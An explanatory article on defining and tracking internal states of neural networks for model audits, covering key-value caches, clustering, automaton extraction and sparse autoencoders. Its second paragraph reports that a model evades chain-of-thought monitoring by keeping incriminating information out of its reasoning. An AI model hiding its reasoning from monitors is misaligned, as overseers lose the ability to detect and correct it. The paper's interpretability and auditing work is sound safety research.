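# What counts as one internal state of a neural network, and how to track it over time in an audit

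## States, activations and the need for a rule

An internal state of a neural network is a condition of the network's own workings, as distinct from its inputs and outputs. Researchers often want to say that a network was in the same state on two occasions, or that it entered a new one. Both claims depend on a rule for telling states apart, because researchers record a network's internal workings as a long list of numbers that differ on almost every occasion, and someone has to decide which differences matter. The research literature contains several such rules, and they give different counts of states, so two people can disagree about whether a state came back in the same recordings and both be right by their own rule.

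The problem matters in practice because auditors of language models look for tendencies that ordinary testing may miss. They can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controls its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, but they are still a reason to examine the network's internals as well as what it writes.

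### The forward pass

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. Most current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). GPT-2 small, an old, small transformer that is still a useful example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, writes out its calculation in full, with the following steps.

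The network first replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small), and adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. These vectors then pass through a series of layers (12 in GPT-2 small), each with two components, attention and a multi-layer perceptron. Attention moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position, compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and averages the corresponding values, giving more weight to better matches. The multi-layer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities, from which the software draws the next token. A forward pass is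 one run of this computation from the input tokens to the probabilities.

Attention and the perceptron both add their results to the vector they started from instead of replacing it, so each position has a running sum that passes through all the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Layers read from the stream and write back to it, but it does no processing itself. Attention carries information from one token's stream to another's.

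An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one site while it processes an input. A site is specified by a layer, a component and a position in the text, such as the residual stream after layer 6 at the ninth token. Unlike the network's weights, which are the same whatever input it is processing, activations exist only for a given input. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a common way of picturing activations, in which each number in the vector is a coordinate. Every possible activation at a site is then a point in a space of many dimensions, and some points lie closer together than others.

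### What carries over from one token to the next

In a recurrent network, an older design, "the state" fairly clearly refers to the hidden vector. The network updates this vector with every new token, and the vector holds everything the network retains about the past. A transformer has no such vector. Once the software has drawn a token, it appends it to the text and starts a new forward pass.

What carries over is the text itself and, to save recomputation, the keys and values that attention has already produced for the earlier tokens. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Attention in these models looks only backwards, so a later token cannot alter anything at an earlier position, and the stored keys and values never go out of date. Pakniyat proves that the cache is an exact internal state in the sense of control theory. Write X_n for the cache after n tokens and w for the next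 token. Then

X_{n+1} = φ(X_n, w) and z = η(X_n, w),

where φ is a fixed update rule, z is the list of scores for the token after w, and η is a fixed readout. The scores are identical to those that the network would compute by running the whole text again from the beginning. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the same point in the language of probability: generation is a Markov process of order one, in which the next step depends on the present state and on nothing else about how that state arose.

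However, the cache is an unusual kind of state because it grows. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a matrix that gains a row with every token, whereas a recurrent network overwrites a single vector. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) distinguishes the cache, which is the memory of the sequence, from the final-layer residual vector, which summarizes the current step. People often confuse the two. In GPT-2 small, the final vector has 768 numbers. The cache holds a key and a value of 768 numbers each in each of 12 layers, or 18,432 numbers per token and almost 19 million when the 1,024-token window is full. The final vector is enough to compute the probabilities of the next token, but the network also needs the cache to compute those of later tokens. An auditor who reports "the model's state" has to specify whether that means the cache or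 a single vector, and if a vector, which site it comes from.

All this describes the standard transformer. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, a variant that runs the same layers more than once. Identifying a site in such a model requires both the layer number and the pass through the loop. An auditor would also have to check whether anything besides the text and the cache carries over from one token to the next.

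### Types, occurrences and criteria

"The same state" is ambiguous because "state" can mean a state type or an occurrence. A state type is a kind of state that a network can be in more than once. An occurrence is one dated instance of a state type, in one run of the network. High tide, for example, is a type of event that recurs, and this morning's high tide at Dover is one instance of it. An auditor who claims that a state has come back is claiming that two occurrences are of the same type.

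An individuation criterion is a rule that determines whether two occurrences belong to the same state type. In the simplest case, it is a matching relation between activations at one site. Suppose the relation has three properties: every activation matches itself; if A matches B, then B matches A; and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The rule then partitions all possible activations into non-overlapping classes, and each class is a state type. A rule without all three properties may still be useful, but it does not give a definite number of states. One can also partition the possible inputs by putting two texts in the same class when they lead the network to the same type of state.

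None of this assumes that a state represents anything. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several disciplines use the concept of representation, adopts "internal state" as a neutral term for a measured condition of a system that may or may not qualify as a representation. An audit also needs to start without assuming that the states it tracks are representations.

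The two occurrences that an auditor compares can be separated on three time scales. They may be a few tokens apart, or many turns apart in a conversation, perhaps with results from outside tools added to the text in between. They may also come from different versions of a model, between which the developer has changed the weights. Pakniyat's formal description also has three clocks, but these are depth through the layers, token steps and tool calls, and all of them run with the weights held fixed. Its equations for the cache therefore don't help in comparing a model with its successor.

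### A network with two numbers

A small example helps show what a criterion does. The parity tracker is a network that reads strings of the letters a and b, one letter at a time, and holds two numbers. The first is +1 if the count of a's so far is even and −1 if it is odd. The second is 0.1 times the length of the string so far. The tracker starts at (+1, 0). Each letter it reads adds 0.1 to the second number, and an a also flips the sign of the first. The tracker outputs "even" when the first number is positive and "odd" when it is negative, regardless of the second number.

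There are fifteen strings of three letters or fewer, counting the empty string, and they lead to seven different activations.

| Strings | First number | Second number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | +1 | 0 | even |
| b | +1 | 0.1 | even |
| a | −1 | 0.1 | odd |
| aa, bb | +1 | 0.2 | even |
| ab, ba | −1 | 0.2 | odd |
| bbb, aab, aba, baa | +1 | 0.3 | even |
| aaa, abb, bab, bba | −1 | 0.3 | odd |

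On the string aba, the tracker passes through four occurrences: (+1, 0), (−1, 0.1), (−1, 0.2) and (+1, 0.3). Whether the run ends in the state where it started depends on the criterion.

### Why exact equality is too strict

An obvious criterion is that two occurrences belong to the same type when their activations are exactly equal. Under this rule, the tracker never repeats a state within a single string, because its second number rises with every letter. Similarly, a transformer's key-value cache gains a row at each token until its context window is full, so up to that point no cache can equal an earlier one.

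The answer is less obvious for single activations in a transformer, since many of its operations could in principle map different inputs to the same output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows that two different prompts almost never produce the same vector at the last token. The proof treats the distance between the two vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Finding one setting of the weights at which the vectors differ rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. They also prove that training by gradient descent does not push the weights into that set. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found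 no two prompts with the same vector.

The proof assumes smooth components, and Nikolaou and colleagues name quantization, the rounding of a network's numbers to save memory, as one way collisions could arise. The proof also sets no minimum distance between vectors, so two different vectors may differ only in distant decimal places. Even so, equal activations at the last token mean little more than that the whole text up to that token is the same. Exact matches do occur, for example when two conversations open with the same instructions, since the activations over the shared opening are then the same. An auditor who finds such a match learns that the texts agree, which the auditor could have seen by comparing the texts themselves.

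Equality also treats activations as different states when the difference between them has no effect. A transformer applies layer normalization before it computes its scores, and Pakniyat shows that this step gives the same result for a vector and any positive multiple of it, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling every number in the final residual vector would therefore leave the next-token probabilities practically unchanged. Some differences in the cache also have little effect. At each step of generation, Oren and colleagues dropped the cache row that received the least attention. The models predicted the text of whole books almost as well with an eighth of the full 4,096 rows, but they needed about half for answering questions about research papers. Two caches can evidently differ in most of their contents and still support much the same predictions,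 though how much of the difference is harmless depends on the task.

Exact equality is an even worse test when the weights change. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. If it is rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model behaves as before. (Their argument leaves out layer normalization.) The original and rotated networks would have hardly any internal numbers in common, so by exact equality they would share almost no states, even though they would give the same answers to every question.

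### Why any region is too lax

Letting a state be any region of activation space that an auditor marks off would allow far too many states. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a single activation as a point and a property as any set of points, so a network with N possible activations at a site has 2^N properties there. The seven activations of the parity tracker in the table give 128 properties, and they can be partitioned (divided completely into non-overlapping classes) in 877 ways. A real model has too many properties to survey in practice, and in the idealized case of infinitely many activations there are more properties than finite descriptions. Pierucci and colleagues therefore regard most of these regions as arbitrary cuts that correspond to nothing the network tracks or uses.

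The result of Nikolaou and colleagues makes the problem harder for transformers. In the parity tracker, the strings ab and ba lead to the same activation, so no division of its activations can sort strings by their first letter. But if every prompt to a transformer has its own vector, then for any set of prompts, some region of activation space contains their vectors and no other prompt's. For example, some region contains exactly the vectors of the prompts an auditor ran on a Tuesday. The auditor could call it a "Tuesday state" and use it to classify the prompts so far with perfect accuracy. The existence of a region that fits the cases is therefore no evidence that the network has a corresponding state.

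We need a rule to narrow the choice. Pierucci and colleagues reserve the word "representation" for internal structure that varies systematically with some regularity across a defined range of contexts and plays a reproducible part in the model's computation. This excludes the Tuesday state, but it does not determine a single partition, because several quite different divisions of the same activations might meet this definition.

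### Vehicle and content

We must also choose whether a criterion sorts the vehicles of representations or their contents. In philosophy of mind, a vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries a representation, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, finds that researchers have used "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in activation space and sometimes a property of the input, such as fur or a curve. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that the two senses go with different research questions: which contents a model learns to represent, and which parts of the network carry them.

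The distinction between vehicles and contents matters for counting states because one can change without the other. The rotated network described above has different vehicles from the original but, on any reasonable view, the same contents. The opposite case, in which the vehicle is the same but the content differs, may arise when somebody copies an activation from one model into another. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments of this kind and uses the distinction to set the scope of its causal claim. If a transplanted vector changes the receiving model's output, the vehicle has had an effect there, but whether it still represents what it did in the original model remains open.

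Content is also easy to misidentify. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) imagine an experimenter who looks for the brain's response to ripeness in apples but tests only a variety that turns red as it ripens. The experimenter will mistake a response to colour for a response to ripeness until they test apples that stay green when ripe. To guard against such mistakes, the paper distinguishes four kinds of evidence. A response is sensitive to a property if it carries information about that property, specific if it varies mostly when that property varies, invariant if changes in other properties don't affect it, and functional if later processing uses it.

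The second number of the parity tracker carries complete information about the length of the string, but the output never depends on it. The number changes only when the length changes, and the parity of the a's has no influence on it, so an auditor who checked sensitivity, specificity and invariance would find a flawless representation of length. Yet deleting it would not change any answer. Baker and colleagues also distinguish information that a system could use from information that it does use, and they report that the disciplines disagree about whether unused information counts as a representation at all.

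Over all strings, the parity tracker has infinitely many possible activations, because its second number can keep growing as more letters arrive, but its output takes only two values. Although its arithmetic is fully known and fits in a few lines, we can't say how many states it has until we choose a criterion for counting them.

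## States as groups of similar activations

Exact equality separates almost all activations, and arbitrary regions can group any of them together. Counting two activations as the same state when they are close falls between these extremes, but it does not produce a partition. Suppose that two activations of the parity tracker match when they are at most 0.15 apart. Then (+1, 0.2) matches both (+1, 0.1) and (+1, 0.3), but those two are 0.2 apart and do not match each other.

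Researchers divide the activation space into parts and label each activation by the part it falls in. If c(h) is the label of activation h, two occurrences with activations h₁ and h₂ belong to the same state type when c(h₁) = c(h₂). The parts may be the cells of a grid, which cuts the range of each coordinate into intervals, or the clusters that an algorithm finds in a sample of recorded activations. In k-means clustering, the analyst chooses a number k, and the algorithm looks for k centres that minimise the average squared distance from an activation to its nearest centre. Each activation then belongs to the cluster of its nearest centre. The drawback of any such partition is that two activations on opposite sides of a boundary belong to different state types, however close they are.

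Marzouk (2020) suggests in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* that closeness between activations matters because the network's update function is smooth. Let f be the function that updates a recurrent network's hidden vector on a given letter. If ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for some modest constant L, two nearby vectors that receive the same letter stay fairly close. In the parity tracker, L is exactly 1 because either letter leaves the distance between two activations unchanged. But the bound does not cover the readout, where a threshold can separate nearby activations. For example, the tracker would output "even" at +0.01 and "odd" at −0.01.

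### Extracting an automaton from clusters

Much of the evidence about this criterion comes from recurrent networks trained on artificial languages, because researchers know the correct states in advance. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and letter. It accepts a string if it finishes in a state designated as accepting. The regular languages are the sets of strings that such machines can recognise. For example, an automaton with two states can recognise the strings with an even number of a's. According to the clustering hypothesis, the hidden vectors of a network that has learned a regular language form clusters that correspond to the automaton's states.

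Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this hypothesis to recover automata from trained networks, and Marzouk describes the general method. The analyst runs the network on many strings and records the hidden vector after every letter. A grid or a clustering algorithm divides these vectors into groups, and each group becomes a provisional state that accepts or rejects according to the network's output there. For each provisional state and each letter, the analyst draws an arrow to the group containing the next hidden vector. Two vectors in one group may move to different groups on the same letter, in which case the analyst usually keeps the most frequent arrow. Finally, a standard minimisation algorithm merges provisional states that accept and reject the same continuations, even when their hidden vectors are far apart.

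Omlin and Giles grouped activations with a grid. They cut each neuron's output range, 0 to 1, into q equal intervals, so N neurons give q^N cells (6,561 for eight neurons and q = 3). To avoid visiting every cell, their algorithm explores short strings before long ones and uses the first vector that lands in a cell to represent the whole cell. When a letter leads to a cell that the search has already reached, the algorithm draws an arrow to that cell and stops exploring that branch. Because it follows only one vector from each cell, no cell gets conflicting arrows for the same letter.

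For the parity tracker, a grid might cut the first number at zero and the second into intervals 0.25 wide. The search starts at (+1, 0). The letter b leads to (+1, 0.1), which is in the same cell, so the algorithm draws a loop. The letter a leads to (−1, 0.1), which is in a new cell. From there, b leads to (−1, 0.2), in the same cell, and a leads to (+1, 0.2), back in the first cell. The search stops with two states, even and odd, without reaching the cells that longer strings occupy. But if the intervals are only 0.05 wide, every letter leads to a new cell, and because the second number has no upper limit, the search never stops.

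In a network with bounded outputs the search does stop, but the resulting automaton can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which Marzouk calls state explosion. A grid that is too coarse merges strings that the network treats differently. Marzouk knows of no way to set the resolution except trying several values. Omlin and Giles acknowledge that different values of q can yield different automata from the same network, although minimisation makes many of them identical. They aim for the smallest q whose automaton accounts for the training strings. In Marzouk's experiments the grid did poorly, and a method that builds the automaton by querying the network was faster and more accurate than both the grid and k-means.

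### Clusters and known states

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested the clustering hypothesis on a larger scale. They took 59 regular languages, most of them defined by randomly generated automata with up to 12 states, and trained 1,416 small recurrent networks of four types. They kept the 1,350 that classified at least 80% of test strings correctly. For each network, they ran 2,000 strings through both the network and the true automaton. This produced about 10,000 different hidden vectors, each paired with the automaton's state at that step. They then grouped the vectors using several clustering algorithms, which were not given the automaton's states.

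To score a cluster k, Muškardin and colleagues used its entropy, which they call ambiguity:

amb(k) = −Σ_q p_q log_{|Q|} p_q,

where p_q is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to automaton state q, and |Q| is the number of automaton states. A cluster whose vectors all belong to one state scores 0. A cluster that mixes all the states in equal proportions scores 1. For the parity tracker, a group of purely even strings would score 0, and a half-and-half mixture of even and odd strings would score 1. The score for a whole clustering is the average over its clusters, weighted by size, and a clustering is perfect if that average is 0.

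The results support the hypothesis only if the analyst allows many more clusters than there are states. With eight times as many clusters as states, k-means was perfect for 58% of the networks. Its ambiguity averaged 0.018 but reached 0.67 in the worst case. Muškardin and colleagues infer that the networks learn several versions of the same state. The networks they built by hand to run a given automaton show a simple way this can happen. Each transition had its own cluster, so the same state had different activations depending on which state and letter had led to it. An auditor who counts clusters in such a network will report too many states. Minimisation can correct the count, and the automata that Muškardin and colleagues extracted from perfect clusterings did reduce to the true ones.

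Using even more clusters improves the score but makes it meaningless. Another algorithm, mean shift, got a perfect score on 1,331 of the 1,350 networks at its finest setting, but it produced up to 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 vectors. A cluster with a single member can't be ambiguous, and Muškardin and colleagues concede that high accuracy is trivial with so many clusters.

The clusters were also clearest in gated recurrent units, which have learned gates that control what the network keeps. They were least clear in networks of ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, perhaps because ReLU activations have no upper bound. In the networks that Muškardin and colleagues followed through training, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. This is decent evidence that the clusters are related to how the networks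 solve the task. But logistic regression, trained with the true states as labels, separated those states perfectly in 91% of the networks, so in many networks the states were distinguishable even though k-means failed to find them.

In 2007 the philosopher Nicholas Shea made the stronger claim that clusters are the vehicles of a network's representations, as Townsend (2023) recounts in *Representation in Neural Networks*. A new input may differ from everything in the training data and still produce an activation inside an existing cluster, which would explain why the network handles it correctly. Two networks with different weights can also share a cluster if the same inputs activate it in both. However, real clusters are often less tidy than this account suggests. Townsend trained small networks to sort light spectra into five colours and found that their activations crowded along the edges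 and into the corners of the space. He notes that neighbouring clusters may have no substantial gap between them. He also objects that a network transforms individual activations, not clusters as such, so if content is to have effects, we should assign it to every activation in a cluster rather than to the cluster itself.

### Cells in a language model

No automaton is known for language models, but researchers have applied the same method to them. In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe an early framework for this, which they tried on three open models, Alpaca-7b, Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-13b-Instruct. Each token in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model produces 131,072 numbers (4,096 in each of 32 layers), so they first reduced the dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions along which the recorded activations vary most.

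They then partitioned the reduced space into cells, using either a grid or clustering. The grids divided 3, 5 or 10 directions into 5, 10 or 15 intervals each, giving between 125 and more than 576 billion cells. The clusterings had 200, 400 or 600 cells. They built a Markov chain over these cells, in which the probability of moving from cell i to cell j is the fraction of recorded moves out of i that went to j. In other versions they added a layer of hidden states. The chain only approximates the network, because a cell, unlike the key-value cache, leaves out most of the information the network will use later.

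The last step gives each cell a score. To study false answers, Song and colleagues had a second model rate the truthfulness of each answer, assigned that rating to the activations recorded during the answer, and averaged the ratings within each cell. A new answer's score is the mean score of the cells it passes through. In their example, the model claims that water vapour is denser than air. The answer scores 0.04, and the cell at the word "denser" scores 0.01, which locates the error at that word. But a cell may score low because it collects words that are common in false answers, so a low score does not show that the cell is a state of error. Reading it that way could repeat the mistake of the experimenter with the red apples, who confused colour with ripeness.

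Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings and checked how many gave significantly different transition probabilities for normal and abnormal runs. The share was 20% for Alpaca on a set of questions that invite false answers, 33% for Llama2 on the same questions, and 64% for CodeLlama on a programming test. About 5% would pass by chance at the threshold they used, so some of the partitions detect a real difference, but most settings missed it on most tasks. Two auditors could follow this method, choose different settings, and disagree about whether a model had returned to an earlier state.

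### Linear regions

We can partition the inputs to a ReLU network without a distance measure or a choice of k. A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it acts as a single linear map (plus a constant). All inputs with the same on-off pattern form a flat-sided region called a polytope, or linear region. An auditor could count two occurrences as the same state when they fall in the same region, because the network applies the same map to both.

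The trouble is the number of regions. Each unit in the first layer adds one flat boundary, and n boundaries in general position divide a space of d dimensions into

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries out of n. A layer of just 100 units that reads 10 numbers can therefore have about 19 trillion regions, and later layers subdivide them further. Few recorded activations would ever share one, which brings back the problem with exact equality. The regions are also a poor guide to behaviour. The network's output changes continuously across a boundary, so two neighbours in different regions can have almost the same output, while two distant points in one region can have very different outputs. A standard transformer doesn't have exact linear regions anyway, because attention and layer normalization multiply and divide activations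 by one another.

In the parity tracker, linear regions have the opposite problem. The update for a given letter is the same linear map everywhere, so even and odd activations fall in one region, although the readout separates them. A proposal by Azhar, which Townsend reviews, uses "polytope" for this coarser kind of region, in which all activations lead to the same output classification. The tracker has two such regions, but this definition groups activations by output rather than by similarity.

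### Scale, metric and the number of clusters

Clustering avoids this large number of regions, but its results depend on the auditor's choices, and in the parity tracker we can calculate how much. Suppose a sample has equally many strings of each length from 1 to 10, and half the strings of each length are even. Two-way k-means looks for the split that removes the most variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Splitting by parity gives groups whose first numbers average +1 and −1, which removes 1.00. Splitting into short and long strings gives groups whose second numbers average 0.3 and 0.8. Each average is 0.25 from the overall mean, so this split removes only 0.25², or 0.0625. The best clustering therefore separates even strings from odd ones.

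If the lengths run from 1 to 100 instead, the parity split still removes 1.00, but the short and long halves now average 2.55 and 7.55 on the second number, so separating them removes 2.5², or 6.25. The best clustering is now short against long, and each cluster has the maximum ambiguity of 1 with respect to parity. The two splits tie when the lengths run from 1 to 40. The clustering changed only because the auditor tested longer strings; the network and its answer to every string are the same.

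Other choices reverse the result again. If we express the second number in units ten times larger, the length split removes only 0.0625, less than the parity split. Parity also matters more if we keep the original units but ask for eight clusters. Dividing each parity into four bands of length removes 8.81, whereas eight bands of length that ignore parity remove about 8.20, so every cluster in the better division is purely even or purely odd. The algorithm matters too. DBSCAN, one of the methods that Muškardin and colleagues tested, joins activations into a cluster when chains of close neighbours connect them. With the standard neighbourhood radius of 0.5, it would link all the even strings through steps of 0.1 but would not link them to the odd strings, which are at least 2 away, so it would separate even from odd at any range of lengths.

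A critic can reasonably object that such states are products of the auditor's settings. The usual reply is that the auditor can use an outside test to choose the settings. Omlin and Giles tested their grids against the training strings, and Muškardin and colleagues tested their clusters against known automata. For the tracker, we could require the smallest number of clusters for which no cluster mixes the two outputs, which rules out the split into short and long. Such a test has to penalise extra clusters, or mean shift's near-singletons will pass it. The auditor should apply it to activations that were not used to form the clusters.

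*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a recurrent language model gives all strings the same weights as a given automaton. The proof applies to models with one hidden layer of ReLUs and exact arithmetic. In practice, an auditor can check agreement only on a finite sample of strings, and an automaton that passes may still differ from the network on longer ones.

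The test also determines which differences count. If the auditor wanted to know whether a string was longer than 50 letters, the short and long clusters would pass and the parity clusters would fail. Both divisions follow real differences in the tracker's activations, but a two-way clustering can keep only one of them. A finer clustering needs a separate group for each combination of the two, even though the tracker just holds two separate numbers.

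## States as combinations of features

Listing the tracker's two numbers separately avoids the need for so many groups. Researchers describe language models similarly, using features. A feature is a component of an activation, usually a direction in activation space, that researchers take to represent one property. Many features are active at once. For example, midway through a French sentence about a blue square, a model might have one feature active for the colour, another for the shape and another for the language.

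A feature is not itself a state, so an auditor has to decide how to define states in terms of features. The strength of feature i in activation h is written f_i(h), which is zero when the feature is inactive. Two activations could count as the same state if one chosen feature is active in both, if exactly the same features are active in both, or if every feature has the same strength in both.

For the parity tracker we can use three features: "even", with direction (+1, 0); "odd", with direction (−1, 0); and "length", with direction (0, 1). The first number needs two features because the usual methods do not allow negative strengths. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) make the same point in *PHYSSAE* about small networks that solve physics equations, where a quantity with both positive and negative values needs a feature for each sign. After the string aaa, the activation (−1, 0.3) is 1 ×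 odd + 0.3 × length. The fifteen strings of up to three letters give these counts.

| Two occurrences match when they share | State types | Do the types overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| one chosen active feature | 3 | yes: aaa is in both "odd" and "length" |
| the whole set of active features | 3 | no |
| the set and all the strengths | 7 | no |

Both counts come to three, but they group the strings differently. Matching whole sets of features separates the empty string from the other even strings only because its length is exactly zero. If the auditor ignores strengths below 0.15, the number of sets rises to four, because the string "a" now has the odd feature but not the length feature. Matching the strengths as well brings back the requirement that states be exactly equal.

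Requiring the whole set of active features to match is also too strict for a language model. A typical setup has 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, which allows more than 10^180 different sets, so an auditor would rarely see the same set twice. Requiring only 50 of the 64 features to match would make matches more common but, like a distance threshold, would not partition the activations into states.

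### Sparse autoencoders

Most of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each concept as a direction, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by a strength. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assumption as stricter, with concepts corresponding to independent directions, and questions it. A network may also represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. If the 768 numbers of GPT-2 small's residual stream carry thousands of features, their directions can't all be at right angles, and no set of 768 axes can give each feature its own axis.

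A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such features by assuming that only a few are active at a time. It computes

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec,

and training adjusts its weights to make the following loss small on average over many activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

Here h is the activation and f is the list of feature strengths. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each feature, b_enc is a list of offsets, and σ turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column for each feature, which gives the feature's direction, and b_dec is a constant vector. The output ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the strengths and λ is the penalty's weight, which the researcher picks. Every column of W_dec is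 kept at length 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary. In a common variant, the TopK SAE, σ keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed. Both kinds of SAE process each token's activation separately from those of earlier tokens.

### Feature splitting

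The researcher also chooses how many features the dictionary has, which changes what each feature stands for. In feature splitting, one feature of a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that splits into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Suppose a model reads base64 text that begins with letters and continues with digits. From the same activations, an auditor would report one unbroken state with the small dictionary and a change of state where the digits begin with the large one.

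Features can also merge into compounds. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE learns six features, one for each colour and shape, and uses two at a time. A larger SAE may learn nine, one for each coloured shape, and use one at a time. If each active feature counts as a state, the small SAE gives six states and the larger one gives nine, with no "blue" state shared by blue squares and blue circles. Both SAEs give nine states if the whole set of active features counts as one state, but the count still changes in the base64 case, where one active set becomes three.

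The sparsity penalty encourages such compounds. In the parity tracker, rebuilding (−1, 0.3) from "odd" and "length" takes strengths of 1 and 0.3, for a penalty of 1.3λ. A single direction pointing at (−1, 0.3) would need a strength of only 1.04, for a penalty of 1.04λ. With seven features and k = 1, a TopK SAE can give each of the seven activations its own direction and rebuild them all perfectly. The count is then the same as under exact equality. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that a large enough dictionary could in principle do this for every data point.

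Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction by supplying information the smaller SAEs had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated features already there. Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the feature directions of another SAE, which broke down a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger SAEs were therefore more complete, but their features were often compounds, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task. An auditor who counts states by features should report the SAE's size along with the count.

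### Same data, different seed

Even at a fixed size, an SAE's features depend on the random seed, which determines its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same activations, in the same order, from Pythia-160M, a small open model. They compared feature directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. An algorithm matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

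Only 42% of the features were shared between two SAEs trained with different random seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, only 30% were shared. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often foreign words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

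Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that much higher consistency is attainable. Their measure is the average similarity under the best pairing:

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/m) max_π Σ_i |a_i · a′_π(i)| / (‖a_i‖ ‖a′_π(i)‖),

where A and A′ are dictionaries of m features, a_i is the direction of feature i in A, and π pairs it with feature π(i) in A′. A value of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same apart from the order, sign and scale of their features. The reply has a theoretical basis. Suppose two dictionaries rebuild sufficiently varied data perfectly with k active features, and no two different combinations of up to k features add up to the same activation. The dictionaries must then be the same apart from order and scale. On artificial data that met these conditions closely, TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97.

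On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached an average similarity of 0.80. Agreement was highest for the most common group of features, at 0.96, and lowest for the rarest, at 0.51. The average is compatible with the 30% on Llama, which is a share of features. If 60% of features matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80. Song, Muhamed and colleagues also used a dictionary one-eighth the size of the Llama one, compared only the decoder directions, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average similarity and two shares of matched features, one of them under the stricter rule of Paulo and Belrose. Reporting both kinds of measure is better, since a single number can hide a large unmatched minority.

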